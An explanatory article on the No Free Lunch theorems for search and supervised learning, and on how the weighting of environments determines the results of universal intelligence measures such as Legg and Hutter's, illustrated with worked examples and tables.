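# No Free Lunch theorems and the weighting of environments in intelligence measures

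## What does a single intelligence score across environments consist of?

The No Free Lunch theorems are a family of results in the mathematics of search and learning. In the best known, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any two search algorithms have the same average performance across all possible problems if every problem counts equally. This matters for measuring intelligence because several researchers have proposed to score people, animals or machines by adding up how well they do in many different settings. If every setting counts equally, such a sum may fail to distinguish a capable system from one that acts at random, so the score's usefulness depends heavily on how much each setting counts.

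Two informal ideas of intelligence call for a sum of this kind. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took the first from psychology. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared ten definitions of human intelligence and found a shared picture of an individual who deals with some surroundings, can succeed or fail there, and has to learn because they do not fully know those surroundings in advance. They summarized this as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The range has to be wide because skill in one environment may not carry over to another. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played chess superbly, but if somebody changed the rules it would be useless until its engineers rebuilt it, whereas Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player.

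In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a blog post from October 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed a way to score a system on a single task. The method ranks all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, then divides the number of outcomes at least as good as the one it achieved by the total number. A smaller fraction means the system hit a smaller target. The base-two logarithm of the fraction's reciprocal is the system's "optimization power" in bits. A system that reaches the eighth-best of 8,192 outcomes has hit a target of one in 1,024, which is 10 bits.

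The number of bits earned on one task is a poor guide to intelligence. In a comment on Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, Toby asked about the task of printing ten million binary digits with no two neighbours different. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code achieve it. Far more strings of that length would play as a pleasant song, so composing one earns fewer bits, even though it seems a much greater intellectual feat. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only to someone who has already spotted the short program, and that a mind trying strings at random would find it harder than composing the song. He added that he had never equated intelligence with bits in one arbitrary domain. He defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means hitting small targets in many different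 domains without using too many resources.

The two accounts differ on whether a measure of intelligence should include efficiency. Yudkowsky included it so that natural selection, which had billions of years and an enormous number of trials, would not rate as highly as human engineers. He conceded that dividing by resources was "handwaving", and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds cannot be ranked. Legg and Hutter left efficiency out. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. This dispute is about what should count as doing well in a domain. Either way, a single score requires combining results from many domains.

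### Search problems

The simplest kind of domain is a search problem. It consists of a finite set X of candidates, a finite set Y of values, and an *objective function* f that gives each candidate its value. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, give the example of drug design. The candidates are mixtures of chemicals, and the value of a mixture is the patient's chance of recovery. Every test costs money, so the search should find the best mixture in few tests. This is called black-box search because the searcher has no formula for f and can learn a candidate's value only by testing it.

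An *optimiser* is a rule that chooses the next point to probe, based on the points already probed and their values. It never probes the same point twice. Its *result vector* is the list of values it observes, in order. Any measure of performance in this setting is calculated from the result vector, for instance the best value among the first ten probes, or the number of probes before the maximum appears.

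Igel's *No Free Lunch Theorems* gives a small example. Suppose X has four points and every value is 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible objective functions. If the true function has its single 1 at the third point, an optimiser that works from left to right obtains the result vector 0, 0, 1, 0 and needs three probes to find the maximum. One that works from right to left obtains 0, 1, 0, 0 and needs two. If the 1 is at the second point instead, the left-to-right optimiser needs two probes and the right-to-left one needs three. Both optimisers probe in a fixed order, whatever values they find. A hill-climbing optimiser instead probes near the best point found so far, on the assumption that good values are close together.

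Wolpert and Macready count only distinct probes, so revisiting old points does not count against an optimiser. Igel points out that the time spent deciding where to probe next is not counted either. An optimiser that tries the candidates in order is compared on equal terms with one that runs an elaborate simulation before each probe. The efficiency that Yudkowsky cared about therefore does not affect the result vector.

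### Agents and environments

Most of what people mean by intelligent behaviour involves a world that reacts, so Legg and Hutter use the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. An *environment* sends the *agent* an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1. The agent responds with an action, the environment returns a new observation and reward, and the cycle repeats. Formally, the agent is a rule that turns the whole history of observations, rewards and actions into a next action, or into probabilities for each action. The environment is a rule that turns the history into probabilities for the next observation and reward. The agent's goal is whatever the environment rewards. Rewards take the place of instructions, much as a trainer can use treats to teach a dog a trick without being able to explain it.

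Legg and Hutter use a coin game to illustrate that which of two agents does better can depend on the environment. Each round, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will show. A right guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds, while "none" or "two" would each win a quarter. But if the coins land heads nine times in ten, "one" wins only 18% of rounds and "two" wins 81%, so an agent that keeps count and changes its guess will win far more than one that always guesses "one". With fair coins, the learning agent can at best match the fixed policy, which is already optimal.

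Even within one environment, scoring an agent with a single number requires deciding how much early rewards count relative to late ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with another that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 per cycle after that. After 100 cycles, the first agent leads by about 90 to 36. The second catches up at cycle 640 and leads by 936 to 900 at cycle 1,000. The usual solution is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight, but someone has to choose the factor. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's performance in an environment is then its expected total reward, a number between 0 and 1, and any preference for early or late reward is part of the environment's rules.

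Black-box search is an especially simple case of this scheme. The action is the point to probe, and the observation is its value. The environment contains a fixed function, so it returns the same value for a point regardless of earlier probes. Hutter treats function minimisation this way in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, where he has to choose whether the agent should aim for a good final answer, one good value at any stage, or a low average over all its probes. He chooses the average. In the search literature, the performance measure specifies this goal. In other environments, an action can change what is possible afterwards, as when a chess player loses the queen and cannot go back and try a different move.

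### From a list of scores to one number

Put an agent through many environments and the outcome is a list of scores. To get one number out of the list, multiply each score by a weight and add up:

$$S(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} w(\mu)\, V(\pi,\mu)$$

Here π is the agent, μ runs over the environments in the chosen set, V(π, μ) is the agent's performance in μ, and w(μ) is the weight of μ. The weights, together called the *weighting*, are non-negative and sum to at most one. Everitt and colleagues score optimisers by the same kind of sum, replacing environments with objective functions and V with a value calculated from the result vector. Legg and Hutter's formal measure also has this form, with weights that favour simple environments.

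Take two agents and three environments.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.62 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.533 | 0.46 |

B scores higher overall when each environment has a weight of one third. A scores higher, and by a wider margin, when the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, although neither agent's behavior has changed. The second environment doesn't affect the ranking because the agents tie there. A scores 0.6 more than B in the first environment and 0.7 less in the third, so A leads exactly when the first environment's weight is more than seven sixths of the third's. The agents' scores don't determine that ratio, so deciding which agent is more intelligent requires a separate judgment about it.

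A measure can also weight environments without stating the weights. Leaving an environment out of the set gives it a weight of zero, and if the third environment gave rewards on a scale from 0 to 2, its influence on the total would double. Yudkowsky raised a version of this problem against measuring intelligence by average utility, where utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by five multiplies its average by five but leaves its preferences unchanged, so averages for agents with different utility functions are not comparable. Human intelligence tests have a milder form of the same problem. Some emphasize logic puzzles and others language, and Legg and Hutter trace such choices to the culture, values and theoretical views of the test's designers.

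Wolpert and Macready treat an environment's weight as the probability that this particular function is the problem at hand. The total is then the optimiser's expected performance on a problem drawn at random with those probabilities. A weight can also represent importance, so that an environment counts for more because somebody cares more about success in it. The arithmetic is the same, but the weights need different justifications, because a probability can be wrong about the world, while a judgement of importance can be challenged only as a judgement about what matters.

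On either reading, "best" means best under a weighting. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes this distinction for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that plans with a built-in preference for simple explanations. No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own weighting, but AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. Legg and Hutter's *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) likewise allows that an intelligent agent may not be the best possible in any specific environment.

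### Measuring simplicity

A weighting that favours simple environments needs a measure of simplicity, and the usual one comes from the theory of computation. A *universal machine* is a computer that can run any program whatever, given a suitable translation; ordinary computers with enough memory qualify. Choose one such machine U as the *reference machine*, which in effect means choosing a programming language, and write programs for it as strings of 0s and 1s. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x:

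$$K(x) = \min\{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

A string of a trillion 0s is long but not complex, since a very short program can print 0 a trillion times. If a string records a trillion coin tosses as 0s and 1s, almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains the whole string. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than n bits. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

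This definition of complexity also applies to problems and environments. An objective function on a finite set is a list of values, which can be written as a string. For an environment, the relevant program is one that computes the probabilities of its responses. An environment can be complex in this sense without being difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Describing it takes a long program, but an agent that does nothing scores perfectly in it.

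Someone wary of building in a preference, for simplicity or anything else, might give every environment the same weight. Each of the sixteen functions on four points can get a weight of one sixteenth. This is impossible for an infinite collection of environments, because any equal weight above zero adds up to infinity, and Legg and Hutter conclude that some environments must count for more than others. Even in the finite case, "equal" has more than one meaning. Everitt and colleagues point out that a uniform weighting over functions puts most of its weight on functions with hardly any pattern, because most functions are like that. They argue that if a computer program generated the function, it is more natural to weight programs equally, which favours functions with short programs. Toby also had doubts about Yudkowsky's cross-domain score. He supposed it would cover a set of domains, but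 "presumably not over all of them given the no-free-lunch theorems". These concerns raise the question of whether equal weighting is a fair default or leaves nothing to measure.

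## What do the No Free Lunch theorems say, and why are they true?

If all search problems are weighted equally, every search algorithm has the same average performance. Wolpert and Macready proved this for functions from a finite set of points X to a finite set of values Y. The restriction to finite sets matters little in practice, because a computer stores each value in perhaps 32 or 64 bits and so can represent only finitely many of them. A function gives one of |Y| values to each of |X| points, so there are |Y| to the power |X| possible functions, where |X| and |Y| are the number of members in each set.

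The theorem keeps the earlier rules, that optimisers never probe a point twice and that performance depends only on the result vector, and gives every function the same weight. Now take any two optimisers a and b, any number of probes m from 1 to |X|, and any result vector y of length m. Then a produces y on exactly as many functions as b does:

$$\#\{f : a \text{ produces } y \text{ on } f\} \;=\; \#\{f : b \text{ produces } y \text{ on } f\} \;=\; |Y|^{|X|-m}$$

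Because this holds for every result vector, it also holds for anything calculated from result vectors. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the theorem this way, saying that for any performance measure and any score k, the two optimisers score k on the same number of functions. If one optimiser scores 0.9 on exactly twelve functions, so does every other, though perhaps on a different twelve. All optimisers therefore have the same median, worst case and spread of scores, as well as the same average.

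The result also holds for optimisers that make random choices. Such an optimiser is equivalent to picking a deterministic optimiser at random and running it. Since all deterministic optimisers perform equally well on average, the random one performs just as well.

### Why the theorem holds

Drawing a function at random, with every function equally likely, is the same as rolling a fair |Y|-sided die once for each point of X to set its value. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (Alabert, Caballero and colleagues, 2014) restates the theorem in terms of probability. The values at different points are independent and have the same distribution, so an optimiser's choice of where to look next doesn't affect what it is likely to find.

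For a given optimiser and result vector y₁, y₂, …, yₘ, the formula follows from counting functions. The optimiser has no data before its first probe, so it starts at the same point x₁ for every function. It observes y₁ there for the functions with f(x₁) = y₁, which are a fraction 1/|Y| of all functions.

The optimiser has seen the same data on every remaining function, so it probes the same second point x₂ on all of them. Because x₂ is new, the functions' values there are still unrestricted. Each member of Y therefore appears at x₂ in an equal share of the remaining functions, and a fraction 1/|Y| of them have the required value y₂. Each later probe keeps the same fraction. After m probes, the remaining functions have fixed values at m points and can take any value in Y at the other |X| − m points, so there are |Y|^(|X| − m) of them.

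The optimiser's rule determined which m points had fixed values, but the same number of functions remained no matter how elaborate the rule was.

This argument depends on both the ban on repeats and the equal weights. If x₂ could be the same point as x₁, its value would already be known, and the second probe would not divide the functions into equal shares. Under equal weights, y₁ gives no information about the value at any other point. With unequal weights, functions with a high value at x₁ might also tend to have a high value at some particular other point, and an optimiser could then use y₁ to choose a better x₂.

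### Eight functions on three points

The smallest interesting case has three points (left, middle and right), each with a value of 0 or 1. This gives eight possible functions, written as strings, so 001 is the function with a single 1 at the right. The aim is to find a 1 as early as possible.

One optimiser always probes the left point, then the middle, then the right. The other also starts at the left, but it probes the middle next only if it finds a 1 there. If it finds a 0, it probes the right next and the middle last.

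| Function | Left-to-right: result vector | First 1 at probe | Adaptive: result vector | First 1 at probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0, 0 | never | 0, 0, 0 | never |
| 001 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 010 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 011 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

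Both optimisers find their first 1 on the first probe for four of the functions, on the second probe for two and on the third probe for one. The remaining function has no 1s. Each column of result vectors contains each of the eight possible strings exactly once, as follows from the formula when m = |X|.

The optimisers differ only on 001 and 010. Jumping away from a 0 saves a probe on 001, where the left and middle points have the same value, and takes an extra one on 010, where the value changes at every step. So the adaptive rule works well if neighbouring points tend to be alike. With equal weights, the probe saved on the function that fits this assumption is offset by the extra probe on the one that doesn't.

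The two optimisers still perform equally if the goal changes. For example, if the score is the number of 1s found in the first two probes, both optimisers score 2 on two functions, 1 on four functions and 0 on two functions.

The same cancellation happens between methods that seem much more different. A hill-climbing optimiser moves to the highest neighbouring point, while a hill-descending one moves to the lowest. Wolpert and Macready use this pair to show that both are equally good on average at finding a maximum when all functions are weighted equally. The climber does better on functions with smooth slopes, but the descender does better on functions whose highest peak stands at the bottom of a valley and on countless others with no recognisable shape. An optimiser that picks new points at random does as well on average as either of them.

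Under equal weights, every optimiser can still find good values easily. Each probe has a 5% chance of returning a value in the top 5% of Y, so the chance that a hundred probes all miss is 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6%. Wolpert and Macready suggest using calculations like this as a benchmark, since if a method's best value improves no faster than this on a real problem, there is little reason to think the method suits it. Finding the single best point is much harder. Igel and Toussaint give (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) as the average number of probes needed to find an optimal point when n of the points are optimal. With a million candidates and one optimum, every optimiser needs about half a million probes on average.

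An optimiser can still be far better than random search on some set of functions, but it must then be worse on the rest by the same total amount. *No Free Lunch*, Strauss and Balasubramanian's commentary on the 1997 paper, uses this to criticise researchers who announce a new search method because it wins on a benchmark: "you are actually proving it's worse". The remark is fair about the method's average performance over all problems outside the benchmark, if each counts equally. But a researcher who expects problems like those in the benchmark has no reason to care about that average.

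### What the comparison leaves out

Many practical methods revisit points. Evolutionary algorithms, which vary and recombine the best candidates found so far, often test the same candidate again. Wolpert and Macready left repeats out because their number depends on both the method and the function, in ways too complicated to correct for afterwards. Igel and Toussaint point out that such a method can avoid repeats by keeping a database of the points it has tried. Without one, methods no longer perform equally on average. If only one of three points has the value 1, a non-repeating optimiser finds it after an average of two probes, while one that picks at random from all three points each time needs an average of three.

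Computing time does not count either, so under equal weights the sensible choice is whichever optimiser runs fastest. Wolpert and Macready also exclude methods such as branch and bound, which calculates limits on how good a partly built solution could become and discards any that cannot beat the best solution found so far. Such a method uses knowledge of the objective function's structure, so it is not black-box search.

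The theorem also does not cover comparisons on individual functions. Wolpert and Macready show this with three points and the values 1, 2 and 3. Optimiser A starts at the left, then goes to the middle if it finds a 1 or a 2 and to the right if it finds a 3. Optimiser B starts in the middle, then goes to the left if it finds a 1 and to the right if it finds a 2. Each makes two probes. On the function 1, 2, 3, optimiser A finds 1 and 2 while optimiser B finds 2 and 3. There is no function on which A finds 2 and 3 while B finds 1 and 2.

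To see how this fits with the theorem, suppose Bob also goes right after a 3, and each search scores two points for finding a 2 and a 3, none for finding a 1 and a 2, and one for anything else. Ann and Bob then have equal totals over all 27 functions, as the theorem requires. But Ann wins on six functions, each by one point, while Bob wins on five, four by one point and one by two. They draw on the other sixteen.

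Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes that a favourite algorithm loses to random search on as many functions as it wins, if wins and losses are weighted by their size. That qualification is therefore necessary. Somebody who wanted above all to avoid heavy defeats could have a reason to prefer Bob to Ann without assuming anything about which functions are likely. How often such asymmetries arise was unknown in 1997, and Wolpert still listed the subject as future research in 2020. They cannot arise when the two optimisers probe entirely different points, as two hill-climbers might if they start far apart and make few moves.

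### The version for learning from examples

The results for search came after similar results for *supervised learning*, in which a learner receives a training set of correctly labeled points and has to predict the labels of other points. Wolpert had already proved, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, that pure reasoning cannot justify a link between fitting the training set and predicting well outside it. *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) built on Wolpert's early work and compared the result to a conservation law in physics, since positive performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally negative performance in others. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gives the fullest treatment. Wolpert credited the computer scientist David Haussler with the name "no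 free lunch".

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is labelled tasty or not. Suppose a learner knows the labels of six kinds. The remaining two can be labelled in four ways, all of which fit the data. Whatever the learner predicts for them, it is right about both kinds in one case, exactly one kind in two cases, and neither kind in one case, so its average error is one half. This is true whichever six labels it received, so the average over all 256 possible labellings is also one half.

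The general proof uses the same count. With n points, k possible labels and m labels known, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. For any unseen point, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions, or one in k, give each possible label. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with 19 points and 19 labels, both numbered 0 to 18. The data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and the learner has to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit the data, and about 15 quintillion of them give each of the 19 possible answers.

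Almost everyone would answer 0, because the data suggest the rule f(x) = x. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 18, fits the three observations just as well and gives 9. A preference for the straight line may be reasonable, but it does not come from the three observations. Ebtekar and colleagues call whatever makes a learner prefer one extrapolation to another its *inductive bias*.

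They also show why a common remedy from learning theory, choosing a rule from a small collection, does not remove the need for a bias. The reason for the remedy is that if such a rule fits the training data, it will probably fit new data about equally well. There are 361 straight-line rules on these 19 points, but there are also 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² plus a straight line, including the strange rule that gives 9. Both collections are equally small, so the remedy does not determine which one to use. Wolpert had made the related point in 1996 that low error on a large training set, even with a rule from a restricted collection, does not by itself make low error on unseen points probable.

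Wolpert reconciles this with the guarantees that learning theorists have proved by explaining that the two kinds of result hold different things fixed. The guarantees usually fix one function and average over the training sets it might have produced, and they count errors at all points, including those in the training set. The No Free Lunch theorem fixes the training set, averages over the functions that could have produced it, and counts errors only at unseen points. It excludes seen points for the same reason that repeated probes are banned, which is that a learner that has memorised the training set gets those points right without predicting anything.

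Unlike the search theorem, the learning theorem depends on how error is measured. The tie holds if each prediction is scored as right or wrong, but Wolpert (1995) notes that it can fail for other measures, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1. At an unseen point, each label is correct in half of the functions, so a learner that predicts either one has an average squared error of one half. A learner that always predicts 0.5 has a squared error of one quarter every time, so it does better on average even though it ignores the data.

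Critics have objected more to the uniform average than to the proof. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995), a reply to Schaffer, accepts his conservation law but argues that summing performance without weighting functions by their probability makes sense only in a uniformly random universe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further, describing the uniform average as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible, since it makes every unseen label a coin toss however much data has been observed. They are right, and the proof relies on this same independence between unseen labels and observed data. Wolpert answered such objections in 2020 by saying that the uniform average is a tool for finding out what other assumptions contribute, and that the theorems are not an argument for using it.

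Part of the result holds without averaging. For every learner that has only the data to go on, there is some function on which it gets every unseen label wrong while another learner, which happens to predict that function's labels, gets them all right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore prefer the more modest conclusion that no such learner is universal, meaning successful wherever some other learner would succeed. This conclusion does not imply that all learners are equal.

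### Performance as alignment

Wolpert and Macready's *inner-product formula* covers unequal weights by writing the weighted sum of the previous section in terms of two lists. One list gives an optimiser's performance on every function, and the other gives the functions' weights in the same order. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the weighted sum, which mathematicians call the inner product of two vectors. The optimiser affects only the performance list, while the likelihood or importance of each problem affects only the weight list. A high score requires the large entries of the two lists to fall in the same places, and in this sense an optimiser does well by being aligned with the weighting.

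The eight functions make this concrete. Give an optimiser a performance of 1 if it finds a 1 within two probes and 0 otherwise. In the order 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111, the two lists are:

- Left-to-right: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1
- Adaptive: 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1

Each list contains six 1s, so with weights of one eighth both optimisers score 0.75. If the weight of 001 rises to 0.3 and the other seven weights fall to 0.1, the left-to-right optimiser scores 0.6 and the adaptive one 0.8. The gap is the weight of 001 minus the weight of 010, because the lists are the same everywhere else.

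The formula also gives the theorem a geometric form. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every function. The arrow for equal weights points along the diagonal, at the same angle to every axis. For a yes-or-no measure of performance like this one, the theorem guarantees that every deterministic optimiser's list has the same number of 1s, so the optimisers' arrows all have the same length and lie on a cone around the diagonal. If the arrow for a weighting points off the diagonal, it can be closer in direction to some optimisers' arrows than to others, and the optimisers with closer arrows score higher.

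A similar formula holds for supervised learning, as long as the error measure treats the prediction and the truth symmetrically. Wolpert shows that performance then depends on how well the learner's predictions align with the probabilities of the different functions given the training data.

An algorithm can be well aligned with weights that nobody has written down. Wolpert and Macready mention the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Decades of work have produced methods that suit the instances people want to solve, even though the distribution of those instances is hard to describe. Even when a distribution is known, it is often hard to work out the best method for it.

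Knowing only that the weights are unequal does not help anyone choose a method. If 010 has weight 0.3 and 001 has weight 0.1, the left-to-right optimiser wins by the same margin it lost by before. Wolpert and Macready therefore insist that structure in the problems justifies a choice of algorithm only if the person choosing knows what the structure is and uses it. Unequal weights also do not always produce a winner. The two optimisers tie on this measure whenever 001 and 010 have equal weights, whatever the other six weights are, and some unequal weightings keep all optimisers tied on every measure.

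## Which weightings of problems keep every optimiser equal?

All optimisers tie when every function has the same weight, but a weaker condition is enough. On three points, the functions 001, 010 and 100 differ only in where the 1 is. If a weighting always gives functions that are rearrangements of each other equal weight, all optimisers tie on every performance measure, even if functions with a single 1 have more weight than functions with two. If it gives any such functions different weights, two optimisers will differ on at least one measure.

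### Sets closed under permutation

A set of functions is *closed under permutation* if rearranging any member's values among the points always gives a member of the set. For example, if each string lists a function's values at three points, {001, 010, 100} is closed, but {001, 010} is not because it lacks 100. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that, when a weighting is uniform over a set of functions and zero outside it, all optimisers tie on every performance measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

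Rowe, Vose and Wright (2009), in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch*, prove that all optimisers perform equally on a set of functions closed under permutation, meaning that reordering the values of any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set. They let each optimiser run until it has probed every point. A given optimiser produces any complete result vector, such as 0, 1, 0, on exactly one function. Another optimiser may produce the same vector on a different function, but that function has the same values in a different order, so a closed set that contains one also contains the other. All optimisers therefore produce the same collection of result vectors on the set, and they tie on anything calculated from those vectors.

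An optimiser's search can be compared to dealing from a shuffled pack of cards. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, adapts this kind of reasoning from the computer scientist Joseph Culberson. The values in the pack are fixed, and each probe deals one of those that remain. Unlike in the original theorem, the values are not independent. If one of three points has the value 1 and the others have the value 0, finding a 0 at the left raises the chance of a 1 at the middle from one third to one half. But it raises the chance at the right by the same amount, so what the optimiser has learned doesn't help it decide where to look next.

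The set {001, 010} shows why closure is needed. An optimiser that probes from left to right finds the 1 after three probes on the first function and two on the second, an average of 2.5. One that probes from right to left needs one probe and two, an average of 1.5. In general, if a set contains a function f but not some rearrangement of it, g, then some probing order would produce on g exactly the result vector that the left-to-right optimiser produces on f. Only g gives this vector under that order, so an optimiser using that order never produces the vector on the set, while the left-to-right one does. The two optimisers therefore score differently on a measure that awards one point for this vector and nothing for any other.

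### Unequal weights

A closed set doesn't guarantee a tie if its members have different weights. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, found the exact condition for an arbitrary weighting. They group functions into *basis classes*, each containing all the functions that take the same values equally often. With three points and the values 0 and 1, there are four:

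- 000
- 001, 010 and 100
- 011, 101 and 110
- 111

A weighting is *block uniform* if all functions in the same basis class have the same weight. Igel and Toussaint proved that all optimisers tie on every measure if and only if the weighting is block uniform. McDermott notes that several other researchers independently reached the same theorem.

For example, let 000 have weight 0.4, each function with one 1 have weight 0.1, each function with two 1s have weight 0.05, and 111 have weight 0.15. These weights are far from equal, but they are block uniform, so no optimiser has an advantage. Knowing that functions with few 1s are much more common gives no reason to probe one point before another.

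Block uniformity is sufficient because each basis class is closed under permutation. All optimisers tie within a class, and they still tie after each class is multiplied by its common weight and the classes are added up. Block uniformity is also necessary. Suppose 001 and 100, which are permutations of each other, have weights 0.3 and 0.1. The left-to-right optimiser produces the vector 0, 0, 1 only on 001, so with probability 0.3. The right-to-left optimiser produces it only on 100, so with probability 0.1. A measure that rewards only this vector therefore gives the two optimisers different scores.

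Both optimisers in this argument search in a fixed order, regardless of what they observe. Everitt and colleagues conclude that whenever a weighting allows a *free lunch*, meaning a difference in average performance between two optimisers, an optimiser that never adapts to its data gets a free lunch under some performance measure.

### How rare the tie is

A closed set must contain each basis class entirely or not at all. With four classes there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 ways to choose at least one of them, so 15 non-empty sets are closed. The eight functions form 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets altogether. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, give the general formula for the fraction of non-empty sets that are closed:

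$$\frac{2^{\binom{|X|+|Y|-1}{|X|}}-1}{2^{\left(|Y|^{|X|}\right)}-1}$$

The binomial coefficient in the numerator is the number of basis classes, since it counts the ways to divide |X| points among |Y| values when only the number of points with each value matters. With two values, the fraction shrinks as follows.

| Points | Functions | Basis classes | Closed sets | All non-empty sets | Fraction closed |
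|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 15 | 255 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 31 | 65,535 | 0.047% |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 63 | about 4.3 billion | about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8 | 256 | 9 | 511 | about 10⁷⁷ | about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |

The number of closed sets grows with the number of points, but the total number of sets grows far faster. The fraction of sets that are closed therefore falls double exponentially, which means the number of zeros after its decimal point grows exponentially.

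Block-uniform weightings are rarer still. When eight weights must sum to one, seven of them can be chosen freely. A block-uniform weighting has only one weight per class, so only three can be chosen freely. Block-uniform weightings therefore have measure zero in the seven-dimensional space of all weightings, just as a line on a page has no area, and a weighting picked at random from that space has probability zero of being block uniform.

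McDermott objects that nobody picks problems or weightings at random in this way, and that any particular set of functions, including the set people want to solve, is just as improbable as a closed one. The objection is sound, because someone who gives all functions equal weight out of ignorance chooses a block-uniform weighting every time, however rare such weightings are. The counting does show that the tie is fragile, since the slightest change to one weight within a class of two or more functions breaks it.

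Igel and Toussaint's other argument is more useful because it concerns the kinds of function people expect to meet. Suppose the three points lie in a row, and call a point a local minimum if its value is lower than those of all its neighbours. The function 010 has two local minima, at the ends, while 001 and 100 have none. If a set contains 001 but no function with more than one local minimum, it leaves out 010 and so is not closed. In general, a set is not closed if each of its functions has fewer local minima than some rearrangement of that function's values. A similar result holds for steepness. Suppose every function in the set changes between neighbouring points by less than the difference between its highest and lowest values. Rearranging a function's values to put the highest next to the lowest breaks this limit, so the set is not closed.

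The travelling salesman problem shows how restrictive closure is. With six cities there are 60 different round trips, and the 15 distances between pairs of cities determine all their lengths. Renaming the cities produces another travelling salesman problem, but shuffling the 60 lengths among the round trips usually produces a function that no set of 15 distances could generate. McDermott points out that researchers have confused these two operations and wrongly concluded that the theorem covers the problem.

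Restrictions like these make a free lunch possible, but an optimiser can still do badly on some functions. Droste, Jansen and Wegener, in *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics* (2001), argue that the original theorem cannot hold in realistic settings, but also prove an "almost" No Free Lunch theorem. For every function that a search method optimises efficiently, they can construct many related functions on which it does poorly.

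Suppose a deterministic optimiser finds the highest of a million points within 1,000 probes. Now raise one of the 999,000 points it has not probed above the old maximum. The optimiser sees the same values, makes the same 1,000 probes and misses the new maximum. There are 999,000 such functions, one for each unprobed point, and specifying which point has changed takes only about 20 bits. A weighting that favours functions with short descriptions therefore still gives them some weight. They cancel the optimiser's advantage only if that weight is large enough, so their existence alone does not make all optimisers equal.

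### Ties on a single measure or between chosen optimisers

Both if-and-only-if theorems concern every possible performance measure. If a set is not closed, two optimisers must differ on some measure, but it may be one that nobody cares about, such as a measure that awards a point only for one particular result vector. Optimisers can still tie on a measure chosen in advance. Take the two functions 100 and 011, with equal weights. Every point has the value 1 on exactly one of them, so all optimisers have the same average value after one probe, even though the set is not closed. After two probes, they can differ. An optimiser that tries the left and middle points always finds a 1, while one that tries the middle and right points finds a 1 only half the time.

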